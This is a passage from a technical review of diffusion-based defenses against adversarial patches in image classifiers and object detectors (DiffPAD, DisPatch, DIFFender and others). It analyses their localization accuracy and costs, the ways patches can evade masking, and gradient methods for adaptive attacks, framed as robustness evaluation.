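The right-hand side grows linearly with the patch area, but it is an upper bound, so it only limits how large the restoration error can get. A patch that the model restored perfectly would have zero error and would satisfy the inequality for any area. Guaranteeing detection would require a lower bound, which means proving that every harmful patch of a given size causes at least a certain error. Fu and colleagues do not claim such a bound, and it would not hold for arbitrary patch content. For instance, a smooth colour gradient survives shrinking almost intact, so the model should restore it with little error. Experiments would be needed to show whether such a pattern can also fool the classifier.

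The upper bound is too loose to be informative about real images. On the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, γ is about 10, so √(e^γ − 1) is about 152. For a 256 × 256 colour image, C_ξ is at least √(2d), or 627. Their product is at least about 95,000, but two such images with pixel values between −1 and 1 can be at most 887 apart. If the process runs through the full schedule, the inequality therefore holds for every patch and every possible restoration.

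The linear dependence on area also comes from a loose step in the proof. If each of |A| values changes by at most c, the Euclidean length of the change is at most c√|A|, and this bound grows only with the square root of the area. The proof also covers ordinary diffusion purification, whereas DiffPAD corrects every step to agree with the small image.

The support for the threshold is therefore experimental. Fu and colleagues placed AdvP and LaVAN patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image at random positions, attacking ConvNeXt and the transformer-based classifier Swin-V2. For each image, they searched for the threshold that gave the best estimate of the patch area. These thresholds followed a roughly straight line when plotted against the mean squared error. This is decent evidence that the rule works for these two attacks at these sizes, but I would not assume it holds for others.

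### Localization accuracy and the ablation

Fu and colleagues measured localization with mean intersection over union, the overlap between the estimated and true patch regions divided by their combined area. They reported it as a percentage.

| Patch size | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the image | 82.3 | 83.3 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| 5% | 85.1 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
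| 7% | 83.4 | 83.4 | 86.5 | 86.7 |

The DIFFender papers lack this kind of direct evidence, and the overlap is high throughout. However, the test uses the same attacks, patch sizes and classifiers as the experiment that set the threshold, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar patches.

Overlap is also an imperfect measure of safety. For a patch 57 pixels wide, a window of the same size placed 5 pixels too far left has an overlap of 84% and leaves 9% of the patch in the image. A window 62 pixels wide that contains the entire patch also scores about 84% but leaves none of it. An average can also hide a few complete misses. For a security test, the share of patch pixels left unmasked in each image would be more informative.

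DiffPAD sometimes marks a small window on clean images too. Fu and colleagues show examples where the repainted image looks almost identical to the original, but they give no false-positive rate. With DiffPAD, ConvNeXt's accuracy on clean images falls only from 83.9% to 82.3%.

The DiffPAD paper also measures accuracy with parts of the pipeline removed, using 1,000 ImageNet images and averaging over three runs. The attacker optimized the patches against the classifier without accounting for DiffPAD.

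| Variant | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| No patch detection (shrink and restore only) | 70.7% | 69.5% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| No inpainting | 80.7% | 80.1% | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| Full DiffPAD | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.4% |

Shrinking and restoring the image alone disables most of these patches, but it blurs the rest of the scene. On ConvNeXt under AdvP, accuracy is 70.7%, lower than the 74.9% with plain JPEG compression. Using the restored image only to find the patch, and keeping the original pixels everywhere else, raises accuracy by 10 points even without inpainting.

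Inpainting adds 1.6 points in that column, or about 16 images, and on Swin-V2 under LaVAN accuracy is slightly higher without it. Locating the patch accounts for most of the benefit, as with DIFFender. The exact form of the correction seems to matter little, since accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points when Fu and colleagues replaced it with a version from earlier restoration work.

### What DiffPAD costs

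DiffPAD needs two diffusion generations per image, one to find the patch and one to repaint it. Fu and colleagues count at least four for DIFFender, with three or more for localization and one for restoration. Counting generations probably makes DiffPAD look more efficient than it is, because DIFFender's localization takes only six network calls in total, compared with 20 for DiffPAD's first generation. The number of restoration steps and the size of each network matter more than the number of generations.

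Fu and colleagues timed three defenses on Nvidia A100 GPUs, but not DIFFender. DiffPAD took 2.45 seconds per 256 × 256 image, DiffPure 8.59 seconds and Jedi 0.32 seconds.

Independent testers may have to reimplement DiffPAD themselves. The paper, published at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2025, links to a code repository, but as of September 2025 the repository contained only a notice that the code would come soon. Details such as the missing square and the rounding rule could therefore make two reimplementations behave differently.

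### DisPatch: regenerate, then correct

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each a label and a confidence score. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, such as a person wearing the patch, and a creating attack makes it report an object that isn't there. In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) defend against both attacks. They describe DisPatch as the first diffusion-based defense for object detection, although Wei and colleagues had already adapted DIFFender to an infrared pedestrian detector.

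DisPatch regenerates the entire image before deciding which parts to replace. It resizes the image to 512 × 512 pixels and divides it into a checkerboard of 32 × 32 cells, each 16 pixels wide. An inpainting diffusion model first repaints the white cells, using the black ones as context, and a parallel run does the reverse. If m₀ and m₁ mark the cells repainted in each run, and Ĩ₀ and Ĩ₁ are the results, the regenerated image is

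Ĩ = Ĩ₀ ⊙ m₀ + Ĩ₁ ⊙ m₁

Every pixel in Ĩ is new, but regeneration can damage small objects, so DisPatch keeps as much of the original image I as it can. It computes the Euclidean distance between the old and new colour at each pixel and smooths the resulting map with a Gaussian filter. Then k-means clustering, a standard grouping algorithm, divides the pixels into one group with small distances and one with large distances. The second group forms the mask A, and the output is

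Î = A ⊙ Ĩ + (1 − A) ⊙ I

Suppose that five pixels have distances of 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.60 and 0.70. The two groups average 0.08 and 0.65, so the dividing line is halfway between them, at about 0.37, and DisPatch replaces the last two pixels. No one has to choose a threshold or assume a patch shape.

The algorithm always forms two groups, which is a drawback on clean images. With distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.11, it would still replace the parts at 0.09 and 0.11. Ma and colleagues accept such mistakes because the replacement is usually a plausible version of the same content.

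Ma and colleagues contrast DisPatch's "regenerate and rectify" approach with methods that detect and remove patches. The two approaches are less different than they sound, since DisPatch still computes a mask and DiffPAD also reconstructs the image before locating the patch. They differ mainly in where the replacement pixels come from. DiffPAD repaints the masked window in a separate run that doesn't use the window's original contents, while DisPatch reuses pixels from the checkerboard runs. If a patch is wider than one cell, the model used neighbouring patch cells as input when it generated those pixels. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that patch-like patterns can remain visible in the output, but argue that these patterns no longer have an adversarial effect.

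### Non-adaptive results for DisPatch

For the hiding attacks, Ma and colleagues used 288 test images of people and three detectors: YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR. They tested each detector against three attacks, which used conspicuous printed patches, natural-looking patches and adversarial clothing textures. For the creating attacks, they used APRICOT, which contains 873 photographs of scenes with physical patches.

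The table shows averages over detectors and attacks. Mean average precision (mAP) reflects both the share of detections that are correct and the share of true objects that are found. A detected box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. Among the other defenses, SAC uses a trained patch segmenter, NutNet uses an autoencoder that flags unfamiliar blocks, and PAD uses a general-purpose segmentation model.

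| Defense | mAP, clean | mAP, hiding attacks | Success of untargeted creating attacks | Success of targeted creating attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.939 | 0.686 | 42.4% | 8.2% |
| SAC | 0.924 | 0.701 | 41.1% | 3.0% |
| Jedi | 0.942 | 0.834 | 33.7% | 3.3% |
| NutNet | 0.943 | 0.812 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| PAD | 0.939 | 0.872 | 33.8% | 1.7% |
| DisPatch | 0.951 | 0.893 | 24.8% | 1.3% |

DisPatch has the best average in every column, but often by a small margin, and about a quarter of untargeted creating attacks still succeed against it. PAD has a slightly higher average recall under hiding attacks, 0.681 compared with 0.667. For adversarial clothing on Faster R-CNN, DisPatch reaches an mAP of 0.818, behind PAD (0.888) and Jedi (0.836). None of these attacks took the defense into account. Ma and colleagues tested adaptive attacks separately.

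The DisPatch paper also reports a test on 600 selected video frames of a person with a printed 12-inch patch attached. Indoors, the patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 99% of frames without a defense and in 20% with DisPatch. In outdoor shadow, DisPatch reduced the rate from 100% to 26%, and PAD reduced it to 21%.

Detection with DisPatch is much less accurate when the patch is larger. When Ma and colleagues increased the height of the printed-style patch from 0.2 to 0.3 of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, the mAP of undefended YOLOv3 fell below 0.10. With DisPatch, it stayed above 0.60, compared with 0.903 at the smaller size. A bigger patch covers more of the person and also gives the inpainting model more patch cells as context, but the experiment does not show how much each contributes to the drop.

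Image quality, by contrast, hardly seems to matter. DisPatch uses only five sampling steps per run and takes 0.32 seconds per image. Using 50 steps increased the time to 3.16 seconds and left mAP almost unchanged, at 0.901. In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, and mAP fell by only about 1%. Most of the protection apparently comes from hiding and refilling parts of the image, which other generative models can also do.

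Cell size has a larger effect. With a 64 × 64 checkerboard, mAP for YOLOv3 under the printed-style patch drops from 0.903 to 0.747. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a lack of context around the small cells and to visible checkerboard artifacts. With a 16 × 16 checkerboard, mAP also drops, to 0.888, because the larger cells can cover small objects completely.

### Other approaches from 2026

*AntiStyler* doesn't generate content to replace the patch. It masks pixels whose style looks random and cleans up the mask with spatial filters, which makes it fast. But masking alone can mislead detectors. In the APRICOT tests, Ma and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN and SSD sometimes recognized the black areas left by PAD as objects. A plausible fill may therefore matter more for detectors than it did for the classifiers in the DIFFender and DiffPAD ablations.

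*Diffbias* (2026) also uses a diffusion model but looks for the patch in the denoising process. It assumes that a patch biases the model's predictions in a way that clean content does not. The method samples the most informative denoising steps and scores how abnormal each region's path through them is, using an "energy" with kinetic and potential parts. Further checks on similarity and on consistency between steps suppress background noise. The same diffusion model then repaints the region with the abnormal path.

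*Diffbias* achieved state-of-the-art detection performance under digital and physical attacks on two standard detection datasets and APRICOT, according to its developers. Its mask depends on the intermediate states of the chain, whereas DiffPAD computes its mask from the final restored image. An attacker who replaces the chain with a shortcut that reproduces only its final output would therefore get no gradient for the signal *Diffbias* uses to find the patch.

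## How a patch can still affect the output

DIFFender, DiffPAD and DisPatch compute their masks differently, but all three then copy some pixels from the input and replace the rest with generated ones. This leaves four ways for a patch to cause an error:

1. The mask misses the patch, and the classifier sees all of it.
2. The mask covers part of the patch, and the classifier sees the remainder.
3. The mask covers innocent content, so the defense itself removes something the classifier needs.
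4. The mask is perfect, but information about the patch leaks into the restoration through its starting noise or through the image that guides it.

### The derivative for a fully masked patch

Let x be the attacked image, M the mask (1 on the pixels to repaint), R the restoration and ε its random numbers. The output is

F(x) = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ R((1 − M) ⊙ x, ε)

The first term copies the pixels outside the mask, and the second fills in the pixels inside it. R also takes M as an input, which the formula leaves out for brevity.

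Now take one patch pixel x_j. Let e_j be an image that is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else, and let J_R be the matrix of derivatives of R's output with respect to its input image. If M stays fixed,

∂F/∂x_j = (1 − M_j) · [e_j + M ⊙ (J_R e_j)]

When the mask covers the pixel, M_j = 1 and the whole expression is zero. This holds for any classifier and any length of denoising chain, because the defense discards the pixel before restoration begins.

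In reality M depends on x, which adds a second term:

dF/dx_j = (1 − M_j) · [e_j + M ⊙ (J_R e_j)] + Σₖ (∂F/∂Mₖ) · (∂Mₖ/∂x_j)

When the mask fully covers the patch, only the sum over mask pixels remains in the gradient, so the attacker can affect the output only by changing the mask. But the hard threshold makes ∂Mₖ/∂x_j zero almost everywhere, so the full gradient is exactly zero there. To get a useful gradient, the attacker needs a straight-through estimator at the threshold, or a separate loss on the continuous difference map from which the defense computes the mask.

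### Why the identity is a poor substitute

A toy defense with two pixels shows what goes wrong when BPDA uses the identity in place of the whole defense. The patch pixel has value p, and its neighbour has value s = 0.2. If d = |p − s| / 2 exceeds 0.25, the defense masks the patch pixel and fills it with s. The attacker wants to increase a loss equal to twice the output value at the patch pixel. At p = 0.9, d is 0.35, so the defense outputs 0.2 and the loss is 0.4.

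The identity substitute gives a derivative of 2, so the attacker raises p to 1. The output stays at 0.2, while d rises to 0.40, further above the threshold. Lowering p to 0.69 would have worked much better, because it would have reduced d to 0.245, removed the mask, and raised the loss to 1.38.

A straight-through estimator finds this direction. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mask is 2 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −1.4, the estimator sets ∂M/∂d to 1, and ∂d/∂p is 0.5. Their product is −0.7, so the attacker lowers p. Once p falls below 0.7 and the mask disappears, the direct effect of p on the output dominates, and the attacker raises p again. Because p then oscillates around the threshold, the attacker should keep the best patch found instead of the last one.

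The identity gradient contains no information about the mask. It makes the patch easier to detect here, but it won't always do so in a real image.

It also wastes iterations. While the mask covers the patch, the restored image and the gradient that BPDA computes from it stay the same apart from random variation, so a hundred iterations achieve little more than one large step. An attack on the undefended classifier gets a new gradient after each change to the patch, so it may well produce a stronger patch than this supposedly adaptive attack.

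Fu and colleagues say their BPDA attack on DiffPAD assumes that the defense's output equals the clean input. Taken literally, this gives a derivative of zero, because the clean image doesn't depend on the patch. They presumably used the identity instead, which has the problems described above. The straight-through estimator that Wei and colleagues used against DIFFender does let gradients pass through the mask, but this only helps if the gradient from the difference map back to the pixels is also accurate.

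### The restoration chain does not protect against a missed patch

If the mask is empty, F(x) = x, so the derivative is exactly the identity and the attacker faces the undefended classifier. If the mask misses the patch but covers something else, the patch pixels still reach the classifier unchanged. The restoration only adds M ⊙ (J_R e_j) to the derivative. This term describes how the repainted area changes when the patch, as part of its surroundings, changes. An attacker can ignore it and still have the correct derivative for the patch pixels themselves.

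The length and randomness of the restoration chain therefore do not change a missed patch before it reaches the classifier. This limits the argument by Wei and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues that the randomness of a longer chain helps against adaptive attacks. Only randomness in the localization stage can help against a missed patch, because the mask may cover the patch in one run but not in another.

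An attacker can use this to avoid the restoration chain altogether, by minimizing

L(x) = L_target(x) + λ · Σ_j max(0, d_j(x) − τ)

where L_target is the undefended classifier's loss for the label the attacker wants, d_j is the difference map, τ is the threshold and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum should cover the patch and a margin around it, since dilation can extend the mask from a marked neighbour into the patch. For DIFFender, computing d takes six one-step predictions, none of which depends on another. For DiffPAD, it takes a chain of 20 network calls, so this attack still has to deal with a long chain there, but only with one of the two.

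### Leaks into the restoration

For the derivative to be zero, restoration must receive the image with the masked pixels already blanked out, and its starting noise must not depend on the patch. The mask must also be strictly 0 or 1 and still cover every patch pixel after any resizing.

The DIFFender papers don't specify whether the patch is blanked before the image is encoded. Wei and colleagues write that restoration takes the estimated mask and the attacked image as inputs and follows Stable Diffusion's inpainting pipeline. The standard pipeline blanks the masked area before encoding. If an implementation encodes the full image first and blanks the latent cells afterwards, the remaining cells can still carry information from the patch, because each cell also depends on pixels outside its own 8 × 8 block.

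DiffPAD's correction formula is safer in this respect because it multiplies the guiding image by the map of pixels to keep, which would remove the patch even if someone forgot to blank it beforehand. It is less clear whether the patch can affect the starting point of the chain. In the general framework that Fu and colleagues build on, the starting noise may depend on the guiding image, and the proof of their theorem starts from a noised copy of the attacked image. The proof concerns ordinary purification, but a reimplementation might start inpainting the same way.

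The amount of the patch that would leak through depends on the noise level. A patch of 57 × 57 pixels has 9,747 colour values, so with every value at −1 or 1 its Euclidean length is about 99. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the image is multiplied by about 0.0064 at step 1,000, which leaves a trace of the patch with length 0.6. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1 in the same direction and mostly hides the trace. At step 500, the trace has a length of 28 and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.96, so the network could easily recover the pattern. Inpainting software often has a "strength" setting that starts the chain from a partly noised copy of the input, and a tester should check its value.

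Soft mask edges can also let a patch affect the output. If an implementation smooths the mask and skips the second threshold, a patch pixel may be left with a mask value of 0.9, so 10% of that pixel passes into the output. Changing the pixel from 0 to 1 then changes the output by 0.1, over three times the per-pixel limit of 0.031 often used for whole-image attacks.

DisPatch violates the assumptions by design, because its checkerboard runs can use parts of the patch as context. So the derivative of the output with respect to the patch isn't zero, even with a perfect mask.

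Wei and colleagues link to a code repository for DIFFender, where a tester should check what the inpainting call receives and what its diffusion chain starts from. Fu and colleagues' repository for DiffPAD had no code, so testers have to examine each reimplementation separately.

Any implementation can also be tested directly. The tester sets the mask by hand to the true patch area plus a small margin, fixes the random seed, and runs the restoration on two copies of an image with very different patches. The outputs should be identical. Running the same copy twice shows how much variation comes from the hardware alone, and any difference beyond that means information from the patch is leaking into the output.

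### Invisible patches

The clearest evidence on missed patches comes from an attack that never used the defenses during optimization. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, short for Invisible Adversarial Patch, looked for patches that people would not notice. Their attack first chooses a location where the classifier is sensitive and human vision is not, such as a strongly textured part of the object. It starts from the original pixels there and minimizes

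L = w₁ · CE(target) − w₂ · CE(true) + w₃ · D

CE is the cross-entropy loss for the target or true label, D is the visible difference between the patch and the original pixels, and the three weights balance the terms. The attack changes all three colour channels of a pixel by the same factor, which preserves its basic colour. It stops when the classifier gives the target label 90% confidence, or after 1,000 iterations.

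Dutta and Zhang tested six defenses with ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 classifier and patches of 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. They made the patches beforehand, using the undefended classifier, with "toaster" as the target class. The table shows how often the classifier labeled the image "toaster" after the defense had processed it. MPGD is a simpler attack that changes each value in the patch area by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Jujutsu is an older defense that finds patches with saliency maps and repaints them with a different kind of generative network.

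| Attack | No defense | DIFFender | DiffPAD | Jedi | SAC | Watermarking | Jujutsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvP | 99.1% | 35.5% | 33.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| LaVAN | 100.0% | 53.2% | 39.8% | 50.9% | 3.8% | 54.0% | 0.3% |
| GDPA | 93.7% | 57.0% | 52.1% | 67.1% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 94.0% |
| MPGD | 97.8% | 95.7% | 92.1% | 68.2% | 11.6% | 79.0% | 95.1% |
| IAP | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 89.8% | 99.8% |

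The invisible patches succeeded 99.8% of the time against DIFFender and 98.6% against DiffPAD, so robust accuracy under this attack is at most 0.2% and 1.4%, respectively. Zhang also co-wrote the DiffPAD paper, so the tested version of DiffPAD was probably faithful to the original.

The classifier's output was "toaster", the attack's chosen target, almost every time, which means that the content of the patch reached the classifier. If the defenses had merely erased the object, the classifier would have made many different errors. Dutta and Zhang don't report the masks, so a leak could also explain the result, but a missed patch is much more likely.

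The MPGD row shows that even an unsophisticated attack can evade these defenses. DIFFender and DiffPAD failed against both MPGD and IAP. In a study, 28 participants identified 94.5% of the MPGD images as manipulated, compared with 4.2% of the IAP images. Low contrast seems to be enough for a patch to evade the defenses, even when a person can still see it.

DiffPAD's published constants suggest that it can miss an MPGD patch. It treats an image as clean if the mean squared restoration error is below 62. If the model restores the original scenery under the patch, the patch adds at most 0.14 × 16² ≈ 36 to this error. The image then passes to the classifier without repainting if the rest of the restoration adds less than 26.

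DIFFender fails to stop IAP patches, which are highly adversarial but look ordinary. This fits the view that DIFFender's anomaly signal responds to unusual appearance, and that an optimized patch need not look unusual.

The results for large patches call for some caution because Fu and colleagues calibrated DiffPAD's threshold on patches covering 3% to 7% of the image. If a patch covers 14% and all its pixels change equally during restoration, DiffPAD's rule counts them only if the change is between about 18 and 90. A very conspicuous patch can change by more than this, which may partly explain why even AdvP succeeded a third of the time. But size can't explain the whole result, because at the same size IAP succeeded about three times as often as AdvP against both defenses.

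Smaller invisible patches are also harder to make effective. On an undefended Swin Transformer, the attack success rate fell from 99.4% for patches covering 14% of the image to 72.2% for those covering 2%, but it stayed at or above 90.7% for patches of 4% or more. Dutta and Zhang give no results for smaller patches against the defenses, and testing the defenses at 5% would be an obvious and easy next experiment.

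The defense tests were also purely digital. A physical patch can't easily copy the scene behind it pixel for pixel. Dutta and Zhang started their printed patch from an ordinary sticker image. In tests with no defense and no target label, it caused errors in 70% of cases on average.

### Stickers and generated patches

Results for natural-looking stickers support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Under RHDE, which searches for the best position for a real sticker, Inception-v3 classifies 39.8% of the images correctly without a defense and 53.5% with DIFFender. Under GDPA, DIFFender raises accuracy from 64.8% to 75.0%. Wei and colleagues label both attacks non-adaptive, and DIFFender still has the best accuracy among the defenses they tested. They say RHDE is difficult to defend against because its stickers have irregular shapes and look natural.

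The paper's ablation gives a rough measure of how poorly localization works here. Blacking out the masked area raises accuracy by 8.2 points, from 39.8% to 48.0%, compared with 84 points under AdvP.

Part of this gap may remain even when the defense finds every sticker. RHDE searches for harmful positions, and a sticker over the most recognizable part of an object can cause an error simply by hiding it. Even a perfect mask would not bring that part back. To test whether missed stickers or hidden content caused the errors, one can supply the true mask by hand and run only the restoration. If accuracy recovers, localization was at fault. Wei and colleagues don't report this experiment.

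A face-recognition test also rules out the possibility that DIFFender itself causes the errors by damaging the images. With DIFFender in place, the FaceNet recognition model keeps 100% accuracy on clean images from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face photographs. Under RHDE, DIFFender raises accuracy from 42.8% to only 60.7%, so the stickers must cause the remaining errors, either by staying in the image or by hiding important features.

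### Larger patches

Wei and colleagues also varied the size of AdvP patches on Inception-v3, keeping the prompts they had tuned at 5%.

| Patch area | No defense | SAC | Jedi | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64.3% | 81.8% | 61.7% | 86.1% |
| 1% | 50.8% | 83.8% | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 84.2% | 67.6% | 88.3% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 42.2% | 70.5% |
| 15% | 0.0% | 34.8% | 33.8% | 56.6% |

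DIFFender is the most accurate defense at every size, but its accuracy falls from 88.3% at 5% of the image to 56.6% at 15%.

A larger patch hides more of the object, leaves the inpainting model less context, and differs more from the patches used for tuning. Wei and colleagues don't report how well the masks fit at each size, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Retuning the prompts on larger patches would show how much of the drop comes from the tuning. Whatever the cause, a robustness claim based on 5% patches does not carry over to patches two or three times as large.

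In the first row, a patch covering 0.5% of the image causes errors on 35.7% of the images when there is no defense. A mask that covers nine tenths of a 5% patch leaves the same area exposed. The leftover strip of an ordinary patch will usually do less harm than a patch optimized at that size, but an adaptive attacker can optimize the strip.

### Patches that don't fit one square

DiffPAD assumes that there is a single patch and that it is square or fits inside a square. Fu and colleagues list this as a limitation and give adversarial eyeglasses as an example that might violate it. The restriction is tighter than it sounds because the window has the same area as the estimated patch, rather than being the smallest square that encloses it.

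A strip of 20 × 160 pixels in a 256 × 256 image has an area of 3,200 pixels, so even with a perfect area estimate, the square window is about 57 pixels wide. It can cover at most 57 of the strip's 160 pixels in length, which leaves 64% of the patch in the image. With two separate patches of 40 × 40 pixels, the window covers one and misses the other. A circular patch is less of a problem because a centred square of equal area leaves only about 9% of it exposed.

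A tester who accepts the single-square assumption can still attack the area estimate. Suppose a square patch of 57 × 57 pixels has a conspicuous core of 40 × 40 pixels that changes by 60 during restoration, while the other 1,649 patch pixels change by 8 and the background by 5. The mean squared error is then about 113 and the threshold about 22. Only the 1,600 core pixels exceed it, so DiffPAD places a 40 × 40 window over the core and leaves 51% of the patch visible. The attack works only if this faint outer part can fool the classifier, which needs to be tested, but the results for MPGD and IAP make it plausible.

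DIFFender's mask can take any shape, so in principle it has no special difficulty with strips or multiple patches. A decoy could still work, because one very high value in the difference map lowers all the others after rescaling.

### Masks that erase the scene

A patch can also do harm by making the mask cover other parts of the image. In the formula for the full derivative, this is the effect of a patch pixel x_j on mask pixels Mₖ outside the patch. This effect occurs because the diffusion network uses distant parts of the image when it denoises each region.

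DIFFender's rescaling may produce this effect without special effort by the attacker. Suppose the difference map has a minimum of 0.1, a value of 0.5 on a textured part of the object, and 2.0 on a conspicuous patch. After the map is rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the textured part has a value of 0.21, which is below a threshold of 0.5. If the attacker reduces the patch's original value to 0.25, the textured part becomes the maximum and is rescaled to 1, while the patch is rescaled to 0.38. The defense then repaints part of the object and leaves the patch in place.

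The damage depends on what the restoration paints. For example, before Wei and colleagues added the embedding for the infrared style to the infrared version of DIFFender, the defense made the detector miss 22.7% of pedestrians in clean images, even with the new infrared losses. Adding the embedding only to localization reduced this to 19.5%, and adding it only to restoration reduced it to 14.8%. According to them, the restoration had been painting content in the style of ordinary colour photographs into the thermal images.

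If the mask covers a person and the model fills the area with plausible background, the defense itself hides the person from the detector, which can be what the attacker wants. A test should record how much of the object the mask covers, as well as how much of the patch it misses.

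## Computing gradients through the denoising chain

To change DiffPAD's mask, an attacker has to differentiate through the 20 network calls that rebuild the image. DIFFender's long chain is in the restoration stage. That chain matters if the mask leaves part of the patch exposed or spreads to other parts of the scene.

Most research on gradients through the denoising chain concerns DiffPure and related defenses against faint whole-image perturbations. The methods also apply to patch defenses, but the accuracy figures below do not.

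### The chain rule and its memory cost

Write one denoising step as xₜ₋₁ = fₜ(xₜ), and let L be the classifier's loss on the final image x₀. Backpropagation starts with the gradient at x₀ and works back through the chain one step at a time:

∇L(xₜ) = Jₜᵀ ∇L(xₜ₋₁), with Jₜ = ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

For the denoising step of Ho and colleagues, the matrix of derivatives is

Jₜ = (1/√αₜ) · (I − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∂ε_θ/∂xₜ)

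The fresh noise σₜz has dropped out because it does not depend on xₜ. DiffPure starts the chain from a noised copy of the attacked image xₐ. If the chain has N steps, its full gradient is

∇L(xₐ) = √ᾱ_N · J_Nᵀ ⋯ J₂ᵀ J₁ᵀ ∇L(x₀)

For a Stable Diffusion latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, each Jₜ would have about 268 million entries, so software does not write it out. Automatic differentiation instead computes the product of Jₜᵀ and a vector directly, which requires the activations, the network's intermediate results from the forward pass.

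Suppose the activations of one call take up 5 GB and the chain has 50 steps. Keeping all the activations until the backward pass takes 250 GB, far more memory than a single GPU usually has. At four bytes per value, each latent between the steps takes only 66 kB, and all 50 take 3.3 MB.

Checkpointing makes use of this difference:

1. Run the whole chain forward and save only the latents.
2. Take the latent that entered the last step and run that step again, this time keeping its activations.
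3. Backpropagate through the step, keep the resulting gradient and delete the activations.
4. Repeat with the step before it, until the first step is done.

Peak memory is now about 5 GB, and the gradient is still exact. This requires one extra forward pass through the chain. If a backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, the total work rises from 150 units to 200, or by a third.

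An attacker could store only every fifth latent and recompute five steps at once, but this would raise peak memory to 25 GB and save less than 3 MB. It therefore makes sense to store every latent for diffusion models.

The table compares the main options for this 50-step example.

| Method | Derivative | Activation memory |
|---|---|---|
| Direct backpropagation | Exact | 250 GB |
| Checkpointing | Exact, if the recomputed steps match the originals | 5 GB |
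| Adjoint method | Approximate, from reconstructed states | About 5 GB |
| Surrogate chain of 10 steps | Exact for the shorter chain | 50 GB |
| BPDA with the identity | 1 for every pixel | None for the chain |

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure in 2022 with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a stochastic differential equation. A numerical solver runs a second equation backward in time to obtain the gradient, reconstructing the intermediate images instead of loading saved ones.

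The result is exact in theory, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) points out that in practice it depends on how well the solver performs. Errors can build up over many steps. Suppose that each forward step multiplies a value by 0.9, and the solver approximates the reverse step by multiplying by 1.1 instead of the correct 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. One step forward and back leaves 99% of the original value, but 100 steps each way leave only 37%. Since the derivative of a neural network depends on its input, wrong intermediate images lead to wrong gradients.

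### Shortened surrogate chains

Lee and Kim suggest a different approximation, which replaces the real chain with a shorter one that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker backpropagates through the shorter chain directly, then tests the finished attack on the real defense.

The comparison of the two methods used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves every value a small step in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clips the result to the allowed range. It made 200 updates and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs of the defense. The accuracies are means over five repetitions on 512 images.

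| Defense | Gradient | Steps in the attacker's chain | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Deterministic version, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47% |
| | Full | 10 | 35.96% |
| | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41% |

The deterministic version, which adds no fresh noise during denoising, gives the cleanest comparison because its chain is short enough for direct backpropagation. Replacing the adjoint gradient with the full one lowers its accuracy by 34.5 points, with the defense and attack algorithm unchanged. About half of its apparent robustness therefore came from errors in the adjoint gradient.

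The 20-step surrogate lowers DiffPure's accuracy by 27.5 points. With a four-step surrogate, DiffPure appears 16 points more robust than with 20 steps, and a tester without enough memory for a longer surrogate could easily mistake that difference for real robustness. Against the deterministic version, four steps work almost as well as 20, so the necessary length depends on the sampler.

Adding steps to the surrogate can also weaken an attack. This happened with some attacks when Lee and Kim doubled the noise that the defense adds, so it is safest to try several lengths and report the lowest accuracy. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of memory, and they recommend the surrogate only when backpropagation through the real chain is impossible. Checkpointing makes it possible in most of these cases.

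A surrogate with fewer denoising steps may also produce a different patch mask from the real defense. DiffPAD's detection threshold comes from restoration errors measured with 20 steps, and a five-step chain may restore fine detail differently and so produce a different error map. An attacker could then find a patch that evades the surrogate but not the real defense. Running the real localization stage every few updates would reveal this.

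### Why the identity fits diffusion models badly

BPDA avoids differentiating through the chain by using the identity as its derivative. Lee and Kim found that this made every diffusion defense they tested look much stronger than it was. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA but 46.84% under the surrogate attack.

BPDA also hid large differences between designs. Guided Diffusion Model for Purification (GDMP) adds guidance to each denoising step, pulling the image back towards the input so that the object stays recognizable. Under BPDA, its accuracy was nearly the same without guidance (75.2%) as with two forms of guidance (75.6% and 74.0%). With surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.4% without guidance and only 24.1% and 6.9% with it, so guidance had made the defense much easier to attack. Ablations that rely on BPDA, including those for DIFFender, could contain similar errors.

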